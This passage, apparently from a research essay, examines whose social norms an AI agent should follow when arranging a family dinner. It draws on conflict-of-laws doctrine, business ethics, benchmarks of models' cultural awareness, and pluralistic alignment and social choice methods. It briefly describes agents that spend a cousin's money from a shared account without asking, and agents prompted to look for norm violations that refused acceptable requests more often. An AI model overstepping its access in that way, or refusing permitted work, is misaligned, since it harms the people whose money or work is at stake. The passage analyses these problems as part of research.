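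The agent has to choose between norms when no available action is acceptable under both. The shared account may be the only one with enough money, the restaurant may release the table at midnight, or the relative may not reply to the question about the kitchen. The user's norms and the cousin's can then lead to opposite results, and whoever wrote the agent's rule has decided between them.

### Families spread across countries, and groups that meet online

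If the twelve guests live in four countries, the agent can still follow the norms of the place where the effect falls when it messages guests separately, because it can write to each one at a suitable local hour. That rule doesn't work for a group chat message, which arrives everywhere at once, or for the date of the dinner. If people in one country keep Friday evening free and people in another keep Sunday free, the rule doesn't settle which country's norm to follow. Following the strictest norm rules out both days, and with enough guests it might rule out the whole week.

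Rules based on countries work poorly for diasporas. Suppose the relative's parents moved from A to B forty years ago and kept the customs of the A they had left. People in A may have dropped those customs since, and the neighbours in B never had them, so neither country's norms describe this family. Rome II relies on where people habitually live, which is easier to establish than where they belong, but its exception for closer connections suits such families better, because a family's long relationship may matter more than any address. *Whose Norms?* acknowledges that a country is a coarse proxy for culture, since it can contain many linguistic, ethnic and regional communities. The affected party's norms remain usable in a diaspora because they belong to a person, though the agent must find out what they are without guessing from a surname.

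Now suppose the "dinner" is a video call among friends who met in an online game and have never told each other where they live. The agent can't apply the norms of a place it doesn't know, and the friends' countries may have little to do with how they treat each other. The group probably has customs about when to message each other and what to repeat to outsiders. These may be the best guide, but a new member may not have learned them, and outsiders such as a restaurant or delivery driver have no reason to accept them.

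The user's and developer's norms don't cause this problem, because the agent knows who its user is and has its developer's rules wherever the guests live. That makes these norms convenient to follow, but it doesn't affect whether the guests should have to accept them.

### Local freedom within limits

Companies that work in several countries have to decide which local norms to adopt, and business ethicists have proposed combining local norms with universal limits. Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee set out integrative social contracts theory in the 1990s to do this. Scherer (2015), in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, explains that the theory involves two kinds of contract. Microsocial contracts are the actual, mostly informal agreements of a community such as a company, a profession or a nation. The macrosocial contract is a hypothetical agreement that all rational people would consent to,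 and it sets limits on the microsocial contracts.

Within those limits, each community has "moral free space" to make its own norms. Donaldson and Dunfee count a habit as a norm only if most members go along with it and members are free to object and to leave. The limits come from hypernorms, principles so basic that people can judge all other norms by them. Hypernorms may protect the freedom to object and leave, support institutions such as property and fair legal treatment, or state what is right and good. Freeman and Harris (2009) see a tension in the theory between the certainty of universal principles and the influence it gives to particular communities.

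A family with a shared account could be a small community of this kind. The cousin can stop paying into the account, though leaving the family is harder. The sister whose eldest brother answers for her may not feel free to object, in which case his authority fails Donaldson and Dunfee's test even though everyone obeys him.

When the norms of two communities conflict, Donaldson and Dunfee offer six rules of thumb:

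- If a matter stays within one community and does no serious harm outside it, use that community's norms.
- If a community has a norm for handling such conflicts, use it, again unless it seriously harms others.
- Prefer the norms of the larger community.
- Prefer norms that the economic system needs in order to work.
- Prefer a norm that fits a consistent pattern among the alternatives.
- Prefer a precise norm to a vague one.

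For the late message, "nobody writes after ten" takes priority over "be friendly" under the last rule. Under the third, the country's norm overrides the family's, even if the family enjoys chatting at midnight, but the first lets the family follow its own norm as long as no outsider suffers. Donaldson and Dunfee did not intend the rules to be applied mechanically, so someone still has to use judgement when the rules conflict. An agent's developer would have to turn that judgement into instructions or leave it to the model.

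Identifying hypernorms is harder still. Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven kinds of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, including support from major religions, major philosophies, global industry standards and the laws of many countries. They also list three kinds of evidence that it is not. Scherer objects that the lists seem ad hoc, that nobody knows how to weigh one kind of evidence against another, and that standards and laws often reflect the interests of whoever had the power to write them. He notes that truth-telling has wide support in religion, philosophy and law, yet Donaldson and Dunfee declined to treat it as a hypernorm for market researchers who hide which firm hired them. Dunfee later conceded that people applying the theory had "nontrivial difficulties" identifying hypernorms.

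The diabetes message shows the problem. Medical confidentiality does well on the list because many countries' laws and doctors everywhere support it. But those rules mainly bind doctors and others who hold health records, and the agent is writing for a nephew. The families disagree about whether there is also a universal rule against relatives mentioning an illness.

Some evidence suggests that people reason as the theory describes. *Does National Context Matter in Ethical Decision Making?*, which Dunfee co-wrote, compared Americans working in Russia with Americans at home. The two groups had similar attitudes in situations that involved hypernorms but different attitudes in situations governed by local norms. However, all the participants were American, so their agreement about hypernorms could be due to their shared nationality. The researchers would have needed to include Russians to show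 that the principles were universal.

Courts use a different kind of limit, the public-policy exception. A court may refuse to apply a foreign law only if applying it would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008) uses the same words for contracts. Judges therefore can't reject a foreign rule merely because they think their own is better. Rome II gives excessive punitive damages as an example of what a court might refuse. An agent that copied this exception would refuse to help a husband search his wife's messages but would not object to a family that eats at midnight.

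The exception avoids the need for a list of universal principles, because the judge has to consider only the result in one case. But the judge measures that result against the policy of a particular country. An agent has no country, so in practice the developer's view of what is intolerable would replace that policy. Even a developer who defers to local norms on almost everything would therefore still decide when the agent should stop following them.

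### Combining the rules

An agent could choose which norms to follow according to who bears each burden. It would follow the user's norms about the user's own goods, such as how much to spend on the meal, and each affected person's norms about burdens placed on that person. This applies each set of norms where the argument for it is strongest. The agent would also respect a minimum set of rights, so it would not act on anyone's norm in a way that seriously wronged somebody.

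This rule works well for three of the dinner's four questions. The agent can write tonight to the guest who enjoys late messages and tomorrow to everyone else. It can let the silent guest decide their own answer, while the user decides whether to risk paying for an unused seat. For the diabetes, the relative's norms apply, and if the agent doesn't know them, it can ask its open question about the kitchen.

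The deposit is harder because the agent must know which money is the cousin's before it can apply the cousin's norms to it, and the user and the cousin may disagree about that. The developer could add a rule that anyone with a plausible claim to the money counts as affected. The agent would then sometimes ask a cousin who had no real say, but that seems a smaller mistake than spending a cousin's money without asking.

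The division also assumes that burdens fall on separate people. Each guest can get a different message, but all the guests at a dinner share one date. On joint questions like the date, the family still needs to agree or find a fair way to decide without agreement.

Other combinations rest on other assumptions:

| Combination | What it assumes | Where it could fail at the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| The place's norms, unless the people involved share a closer custom | The effect falls in one place, and people agree what their custom is | A group chat that reaches four countries at once |
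| The developer's rules about asking, informing and undoing, with local norms for everything else | Asking and informing burden nobody much | A relative who learns from a question that software has read about their illness |
| The strictest norm for serious and irreversible harm, the user's norms otherwise | The agent can recognise such harm, and holding back is safe | A kitchen that serves the relative the wrong dessert because the agent said nothing |
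| The affected party's norms when the agent knows them, the worldwide majority's until then | The majority's view is a fair guess about a stranger | A family whose customs are rare everywhere |

Rawls's "veil of ignorance" also supports dividing the task by who bears the burden. He proposed choosing principles without knowing one's own position in society. Someone who chose a rule for agents this way would not know whether they would be the user or the cousin. They would probably want control over their own money in either role, and this division gives it to them. Many users also have a selfish reason to agree, since other people's agents will soon be writing to them and booking on their behalf. A grandmother without an agent can't offer users the same restraint in return, so her protection depends on the developer having included her.

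## How well AI models recognise and adapt to local norms

Whichever rule an agent follows, it must have accurate information about the norms that the rule refers to, recognise when one applies, and act on it. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might answer correctly when a researcher asks whether people in the guest's country mind late messages, but still message the guest at eleven at night because it was asked only for a headcount.

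### Predicting what Americans accept

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, compared AI models' estimates with ratings from 555 American adults. Each participant had rated 50 of 555 everyday scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. In August 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 98% of participants, or 96% when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' ratings.

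The models predicted an average, but the people gave their own ratings, so a person with an unusual opinion counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the norms too. The six models it tested still clearly outperformed the average person.

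However, the models tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four models in the 2025 study rated reading in church as much less appropriate than Americans did, perhaps because they treated "reading" as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. Averaging many people's estimates removes most of the error because people's mistakes differ, but averaging several models' estimates hardly helps. An agent would therefore gain little by checking its judgement with a second model. In the follow-up, combining people's estimates with models' estimates gave the best results.

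### Predicting norms elsewhere

The American results do not carry over well to other countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) returned to the survey of 150 norms in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, and later GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate each society's average rating of each norm.

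The models knew roughly which behaviours people disapprove of. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the real ratings at between 0.83 and 0.87 on average. They were much worse at telling societies apart:

| | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the measured ones | Correlation with the measured pattern across societies | Share of people the model beat, averaged over societies | The same share in the worst and best society |
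|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% | 2% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% | 4% and 99% |

Suppose one of these models has to say which of two randomly chosen countries is stricter about some behaviour. If the ratings follow bell curves, correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 mean it would be right only about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

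Accuracy varied widely with the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more text to learn from. The models were no better than usual on behaviour that people find inconsiderate, which probably includes late messages.

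The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with those measured between the two surveys. Excluding headphones, whose growing acceptance is well known, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates clearly correlated with the measured changes (0.35). An agent working for a diaspora family that keeps older customs could not rely on a model to identify those customs.

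When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. So a model that isn't told where the guests live doesn't give culturally neutral answers. The answers aren't a reliable guide to American norms either, because they were closer to each model's estimates for the United States than to Americans' actual ratings.

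The large share of students in the survey probably doesn't explain the poor results. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only to 0.30. Sampling error also explains little, since a perfect predictor would still have scored about 0.90. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better. The survey also left out most of what the dinner involves.

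### Why scores of cultural alignment disagree

Researchers often call a model more or less "culturally aligned" based on how well its answers match surveys. These scores can change sharply with the method. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average error of the four models above, but it was the worst at matching the pattern of differences between societies.

The language of the question also matters. For 16 societies, Eriksson and colleagues also asked some of the questions in a language used in the local survey. The differences that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated between these societies doubled, from 41% to 82% of the measured size, but their correlation with the measured pattern rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Judging the model only by the size of the differences would therefore make it seem much more accurate than it was.

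*Whose Norms?* found a similar problem when it compared models with people on conflicts between a custom and a personal preference. Qwen often picked the option that most people had chosen, but it was among the worst at matching the share of people who chose it, which is the ability an agent needs if it relies on an acceptance rate. No model was good at recognising which scenarios divided people; the highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini.

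Models also make errors about values, as well as conduct, outside the West. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that models underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, even in local languages, and that this held under two theories of morality.

### Noticing that a norm applies

NormAd uses short stories set in 75 countries to test whether a model can judge if someone behaved acceptably. In one story, Sarah arrives at a friend's house in Egypt and greets everyone individually before sitting down, which is acceptable there. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) reports that the best model, Mistral-7B, got only about 82% of such questions right when given the relevant norm, compared with about 95% for people. The model is small and old, but lack of knowledge cannot explain all its mistakes, because it had been given the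 norm.

*CultureForest* (2026) found much the same with newer models. Even the strongest did substantially worse when they had to write an open-ended answer than when they could choose from a list of options, which an agent doesn't get. The models had a good deal of cultural knowledge but used it poorly, and letting them reason for longer helped little.

One remedy is to have the model list the relevant norms before it answers. In *NORMCRAFT*, a norm generator lists the norms that apply to the situation, and a second model answers with that list as input. For example, when asked for advice about sunscreen in a particular place, the second model also mentions suitable clothing.

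The researchers trained the generator on scenarios that a model wrote around 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Some scenarios stop before anyone acts, some show people following the norm, and others show people breaking it. The generator had to recover the norm each time, so it could not just treat whatever people did as customary.

The main test was SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions whose answers should reflect particular local norms. Without help, the answering model, Qwen3.5-4B, mentioned at least one of the expected norms in 52% of its answers. The trained generator, a larger Qwen model, raised this to 77% by listing relevant norms first. Most of this gain did not require training, since an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B raised the figure to 75% in the same way. Qwen3.5-4B could evidently produce many norms that it left out when answering without help.

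The remedy isn't reliable, though. On another test, CultureBank, the untrained copy's lists lowered the figure from 81% to 70%. Two people also checked answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written them. They found an expected norm in 73% of *NORMCRAFT*'s answers and in 75% of those from an untrained generator that had seen three examples, a difference well within the margin of error. An agent could also mention a norm without following it, for example by writing "late messages may be unwelcome here" in its notes and then sending one anyway.

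### Agents on the web

The best-known test of agents is CASA, which Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) present in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*. It covers online shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. In one task, a user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. A clock is an unlucky gift there because it is associated with death, so the agent should point out the problem.

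Qiu and colleagues summarise their results as awareness rates below 10% and violation rates above 40%, but the full results are more mixed. Agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B detected the broken norm in 1% to 12% of cases. Used as ordinary chatbots, the same models detected it in 8% to 22% of shopping requests and 41% to 57% of forum questions. The researchers suggest that agents search a request for keywords that help with the task and miss the rest of its meaning.

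In a second set of tasks, either the user just asked for a gift and the website offered only clocks, or forum commenters recommended something offensive. The OpenAI models went along with the website in 15% to 57% of cases.

When given two worked examples and an instruction to stop if a request broke a norm, GPT-4 noticed the problem in 32% of shopping requests, up from 5%. But its rate of helpful answers to requests that broke no norm fell from 91% to 72%, so an agent prompted to look for violations may also hesitate over acceptable requests, such as buying an ordinary gift.

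These figures describe agents from 2024, not today's. The GPT-4o agent succeeded less than 10% of the time on 288 ordinary web tasks, so some of its failures to notice norms may have come from a general lack of ability. CASA also used only English and left out norms on which people within a country clearly disagree, so an agent could pass it and still not know what to do about a family's shared account.

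Users, like websites, can give an agent bad information about norms. For example, a user may say that everyone in the guest's country opens presents at once, when people there wait until the giver has left. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries to study why models given a false statement of a local norm abandon an answer they got right when told only the country. An agent is sometimes right to defer to the user, who may know the family better than any model does, but it should defer less readily to an anonymous comment on a forum.

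### Choosing between a custom and a preference

An agent may recognise a custom that someone would rather ignore. *Whose Norms?* tested models on thousands of these conflicts, using a test called PACT. At a dinner in India, for example, guests are expected to wait for the host, but one guest wants to start while the food is hot. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The researchers did not treat either answer as the correct one.

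The models differed widely in how often they followed the custom. Mistral-7B almost always did, and DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-3-4B usually did. OLMo-2-7B was in between, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Most models allowed it more often when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore the custom. Mistral-7B did not, so it would make two hungry people wait even when neither wanted to follow the custom.

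Later training can shift models towards either preferences or customs. After being trained to follow instructions, the Llama model allowed preferences more often, while the Mistral model followed customs more often. A developer who changes models could therefore unintentionally change how an agent treats a family's customs.

The test allowed only two answers, but an agent could ask the host whether the guest may start. All but one of the main models were small, though larger models showed the same broad pattern.

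### Learning from earlier conversations

People learn many local norms by getting them wrong and seeing how others react. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests whether models can do the same. Its 1,264 scenarios are set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a model tries to get something from a simulated local, who will agree only if the model respects an unstated norm. A judge model then gives a score of 1 for respecting the norm, 0 for partly respecting it and −1 for breaking it.

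The researchers compared several ways of helping six small models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families adapt to local norms. Prompting a model to reason about the situation at every turn brought no consistent benefit. Updating the model's memory during the conversation helped some models but not others. The most reliable method was to have the model review the conversation and its score at the end, write down the norms it had inferred, and consult them in later conversations.

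With this method, the average score of the best model, Gemma4-E4B, rose from 0.13 to 0.34, and Qwen3-8B's rose from −0.17 to 0.01. Most of the improvement came by the second encounter. All the models still broke norms often. They did best in the New Zealand scenarios and worst in the Chinese and Japanese ones.

In these tests the models were repeating scenarios they had already been scored on. New scenarios from the same cultures are a better test of whether a model has learned about a community rather than one conversation, and on those the notes raised the two models' scores by only 0.12 and 0.06. The researchers also invented reversed norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of elders, which the models could not have known beforehand. On these, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03, though there were only 15 scenarios.

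Models did not always follow the norms they worked out. The smaller Gemma model's notes matched the real norms about as well as the larger one's, but it scored 0.16 with them, while the larger one scored 0.34. The two Qwen models did not show this pattern, so it may depend on the model.

An agent arranging dinners would learn much more slowly, because nobody scores it after each message and a guest who found its reminder rude may say nothing. Liu and colleagues' simulated locals also represent a whole country, whereas a real guest who reacts badly may be expressing only her own taste. If the agent wrote down "people here dislike reminders" after one cold reply, it would be treating one person's reaction as a local norm.

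### Clues about whose norms apply

An agent can look for the relevant norms in several ways, each of which could mislead it at the dinner:

| Source | What it may show | Who it could mislead the agent about |
|---|---|---|
| Location | the local hour and the public customs of a place | a guest on holiday, or a family that keeps another country's customs |
| Language | a group of countries or communities | Arabic speakers from places with different norms |
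| Stated identity | a group to which someone belongs | a member who rejects the group's custom |
| Observed behaviour | what someone usually does | a cousin who puts up with payments she dislikes |
| Memory of reactions | what someone objected to before | a guest who never complains |
| Explicit settings | what the person who chose them wants | everyone except that person |

Language was a weak clue to local norms. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire in the survey of 90 societies, and none of the four models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using each country's own language made two models' estimates more accurate but did not help the other two. In the dinner example, the agent mostly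 encounters the user's language, which may not be the guests'.

Telling a model who someone is does not reliably help either. In *Whose Norms?*, asking models to answer as a person of a particular country, age and gender brought the rates at which Qwen and OLMo allowed preferences closer to people's rates, but moved DeepSeek's further away.

Identity can also lead a model to rely on stereotypes. The country in a PACT scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models were readier to let people follow their own preferences in Western and Latin American settings, and held people to custom more in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Some of this may reflect real differences in how strictly societies enforce their norms, but the researchers warn against treating the pattern as fact about any country. The models were also strictest with people who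 were in their home country and more lenient with foreigners, so a visitor who dislikes a custom would get more sympathy than a local who dislikes it.

Making models larger may not fix this. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models may flatten cultural differences and stereotype more. The tests can also contain stereotypes. Liu and colleagues had people from the five countries check 100 of their machine-written scenarios, and these people judged that 10% contained stereotyping, mostly because of how the scenarios portrayed Japanese women.

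Guessing someone's identity adds another source of error. Suppose an agent guesses a guest's community from her surname and is right 80% of the time, and that 70% of people in that community object to late messages, compared with 30% of other people. The chance that she objects is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If the agent predicts that she objects, it has profiled her and will still be wrong 38% of the time. It could have waited until morning or asked her instead.

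With explicit settings, an agent doesn't have to guess what is acceptable, at least to the person who chooses them. For example, a user can tell an agent never to write to anyone after nine. Guests can't choose these settings, though they can silence their phones or tell the agent when to write.

### A correct prediction is not yet a reason

Better predictions of local norms would help an agent decide more accurately whether to act, ask or refrain, since that decision depends on the share of people who would accept the action. But a model can predict an unjust norm as well as a just one. For example, knowing that 90% of people somewhere would let a husband read his wife's messages gives the agent no reason to search them for him.

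The prediction may also not apply to an AI agent, because the surveys asked how people should behave. *Cultural Compass* (2026) cites research showing that people expect different things of AI agents than of other people. For example, they care less about whether favours are returned. These expectations also vary between cultures. Even if an agent knew exactly how a guest's relatives treat one another, it could not infer from this how she wants the agent to behave.

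Agents that acted on their predictions could also change the norms they were predicting. If every agent assumed that an eldest brother answers invitations for his family, restaurants and relatives would get used to hearing only from him, and the records available to later models would contain even more evidence of the custom. Those records would not include his sister's objection, because no agent had asked her.

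## Whether pluralistic alignment can guide actions

An agent that knows how many people would accept an action still has to decide whether to take it. Pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with differing values instead of one average preference, might help, but most research on it concerns what a model writes. A chatbot asked whether it is rude to message dinner guests at half past ten can explain that people disagree, but an agent has to choose whether to send the message.

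### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism means adopting a chosen perspective, and distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of views. Suppose that 60% of some population accept a late message:

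| | A model that answers whether the message is acceptable | An agent that has to send it or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | explains why some people welcome it and others find it rude | still has to choose |
| Steerable | answers as, for example, the parent of a baby would | does what the chosen perspective favours |
| Distributional | says yes 60% of the time | sends it 60% of the time |

Sorensen and colleagues expect their definitions to cover actions as well as text. They suggest that steerable agents could suit different users, and that distributional pluralism could help model what agents such as drivers might do. Both uses are sensible, but neither helps an agent when its user and the user's cousin want different things.

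### A list of reasonable actions

In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. To find the window for a question, researchers could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. They could then check how many of the reasonable answers a model includes and how many unreasonable ones it adds.

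Developers can train a model for this by collecting many reasonable answers to a question and teaching the model to combine them. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used several models, each representing a community, and another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to do this directly.

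An agent could make such a list before it acts. For the restaurant's deposit, the list might include paying from the shared account, asking the cousin first, paying from the user's own account and asking the restaurant to hold the table without a deposit. Considering all four makes the agent more likely to find one that nobody minds. But it can't carry out all four, and trying them in turn would be worse than choosing one. If it paid from the shared account, then asked the cousin, then returned the money and paid again from the user's account, everyone would have a reason to object.

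The minimum level of support that the developer sets for including an answer also matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot that omits a view held by 8% of people leaves its reader slightly less well informed, but an agent that omits an action preferred by 8% may drop the only one that the cousin would accept. Including every fringe view gives a false impression of balance, though, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has.

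Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. The research on Overton pluralism that met their criteria always used a whole population as the reference and never compared countries or subgroups. Their review suggests that researchers have hardly tested whether a model can list the range of views among people like the guests.

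### Somebody has to choose the perspective

A steerable model answers from a perspective it is given, such as a culture, philosophy or value. Developers can specify the perspective in a prompt or train the model on examples from a group. Researchers then have people, or models trained to recognise a particular value, judge whether the answers reflect that perspective.

Steerable pluralism suits agents best of the three kinds, because a single perspective often favours a single action. But somebody has to choose the perspective. If the user chooses, the agent will treat the cousin's money as the user thinks right. A developer could use steering to apply any of the rules for choosing between the user's norms and other people's, but would still have to pick the rule. Choosing a group's perspective also brings back the problems of stereotyping and disagreement within the group.

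An agent can also do the right thing without adopting the perspective at all. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests how well models follow the way particular organisations make decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's process produced about equally accurate results. Similarly, an agent told to think like the parents of a baby might wait until morning to message them only because it always does. Its user would discover this if the dinner moved to a different town, the parents wanted to know at once, and the agent still waited.

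### Matching the spread of views

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of some population do. Sorensen and colleagues tested several models for this by comparing the models' answer probabilities with survey results, before and after training them to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, Gemma 7B's distance from Japanese opinion rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Almost all the other models also moved further from people's answers. The models are old, but the result suggests that ordinary training can make a model worse at representing disagreement.

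Even a perfect match would be a poor guide to action. Suppose agents are about to decide whether to send a late reminder to each of 1,000 people. Of these people, 600 would accept the reminder and 400 would not, but the agents don't know who is who. Call it a mismatch if an agent writes to someone who objects, or holds back from someone who would have accepted. The average results are:

| What the agents do | Mismatches among the 600 who accept | Mismatches among the 400 who object | Total |
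|---|---|---|---|
| Always write | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Write at random 60% of the time | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Toss a coin | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Never write | 600 | 0 | 600 |

If the agents write with probability q, the expected number of mismatches is 600(1 − q) + 400q, or 600 − 200q. This is lowest when q is 1, so if the only goal is to avoid mismatches, the agents should always write. Copying the population's spread of views would produce 80 more mismatches on average than following the majority.

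Always writing puts every mistake on the minority, though. The 60% policy shares the mistakes, since 160 of the 400 objectors now get no reminder, and this could count in its favor. But they are spared by chance, not because the agent considered what they want. The risks also remain unequal, because each objector has a 60% chance of a mismatch and everyone else has a 40% chance. A coin toss would give everyone the same risk but cause 20 more mistakes than the 60% policy. People also can't plan around an agent that behaves at random. For example, a guest who got no late messages in May may leave the phone on in June and then get one.

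The count also weights both kinds of mismatch equally. Suppose that missing a welcome reminder loses 2 points and getting an unwelcome one loses 5, as in the earlier example of choosing whether to act, ask or refrain. The total loss is 2,000 points if the agents always write, 1,680 if they write 60% of the time, and 1,200 if they never write. Asking everyone first, at 0.5 points each, would lose only 500 if people answered truthfully. An agent should therefore use the spread of views as evidence about whether to act or ask, rather than match how often it acts to the share of people who approve.

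Varying the action is easier to defend when a group makes the same decision repeatedly. If 60% of a family prefer dinner on Saturday and 40% prefer Sunday, a majority vote will choose Saturday every time. Holding four dinners in ten on Sunday lets the minority have its preferred day some of the time, and the family can agree on the dates in advance instead of choosing them at random.

A model can also match a population overall while being wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose an option and one in which 20% do. A model that reversed these figures would still predict the correct overall share of 50%. If an agent used the reversed figures as probabilities when choosing for each person, it would choose wrongly for 68% of people in each group (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), compared with 50% if it tossed a coin.

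### Votes, scores and bargains

Social choice theory studies ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Voting is the most familiar, but it doesn't always produce a clear winner. Suppose three cousins rank the possible evenings for the dinner:

- Ana prefers Friday, then Saturday, then Sunday.
- Ben prefers Saturday, then Sunday, then Friday.
- Chloe prefers Sunday, then Friday, then Saturday.

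The cousins prefer Friday to Saturday by two votes to one, Saturday to Sunday, and Sunday to Friday. If the agent first asks them to choose between Friday and Saturday and then puts the winner against Sunday, they choose Sunday. If it starts with Saturday and Sunday, they choose Friday. The agent can therefore decide the result without meaning to, by the order in which it holds the votes.

An alternative is to score how much each person likes each option. Sorensen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a "jury" represents the people whose preferences count, and a welfare function combines the jurors' scores. For n jurors with scores j₁ to jₙ, one family of functions is

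w = ((1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much the function avoids inequality. At 0, the function gives the ordinary average. At 1, where the formula itself breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. Suppose three guests give a message tonight scores of 9, 9 and 1, and a message tomorrow 5 each:

| | Tonight | Tomorrow | Choice |
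|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.3 | 5 | tonight |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.3 | 5 | tomorrow |
| Lowest score (α without limit) | 1 | 5 | tomorrow |

The choice changes when α is about 0.7, and the guests' scores don't determine which value the agent should use. The method also assumes that a score of 5 means the same for every guest. Sorensen and colleagues add that an ordinary average can give too much influence to people with extreme preferences, and that majority rule can oppress a minority.

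In bargaining, what people can do without an agreement also matters. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose paying the deposit from the shared account is worth 6 to the user and 1 to the cousin, while each paying half from their own account is worth 4 to both. If there is no dinner without an agreement, and both value that at 0, the products are 6 and 16, so under Nash's proposal they should each pay half.

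Suppose the user's agent has the password and can pay from the shared account without asking, which is worth 5 to the user and 0 to the cousin. Splitting the bill would leave the user worse off than paying without asking, so the only bargain left is to use the shared account with the cousin's reluctant consent. A method that seems fair can therefore reward whoever has access to the money. A developer could prevent this by treating unauthorised payment as unavailable, but that already assumes the cousin has a right to refuse.

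### Letting people, or their agents, talk it over

Votes and scores treat people's preferences as fixed, but people can change their minds or think of new options when they deliberate. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways AI can help. The Habermas Machine drafts group statements from people's opinions and criticisms, and participants often prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. Generative social choice produces a short list of statements that represents a group's views proportionally. Both methods produce text, and people can agree on a text while still disagreeing about what to do.

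Anthis and colleagues ran into this problem. They first had AI agents, speaking for simulated people, write policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed at the earliest possible point every time, and the simulated people were readily satisfied. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget between four priorities and got more disagreement. A written policy can include a sentence for everyone, but giving more money to one priority leaves less for the others.

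They then had 746 Americans try three ways of setting such a budget. In one, each person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent that had interviewed the person represented them in a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining in, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants considered the two discussions about equally fair.

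This exercise asked people to make a decision rather than judge answers, but the decision was about funding AI safety, not about what an agent may do to a cousin. Each participant was also the only human in their discussion, so nobody had to accept a budget that another real person disliked.

In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions, the result depended on how the agents argued. People got a budget closer to their own preference if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. If the twelve dinner guests each sent an agent to negotiate the date, a guest who asked for a brief, polite agent might end up with the least convenient evening. In the study with real people, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

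### Public input to the rules

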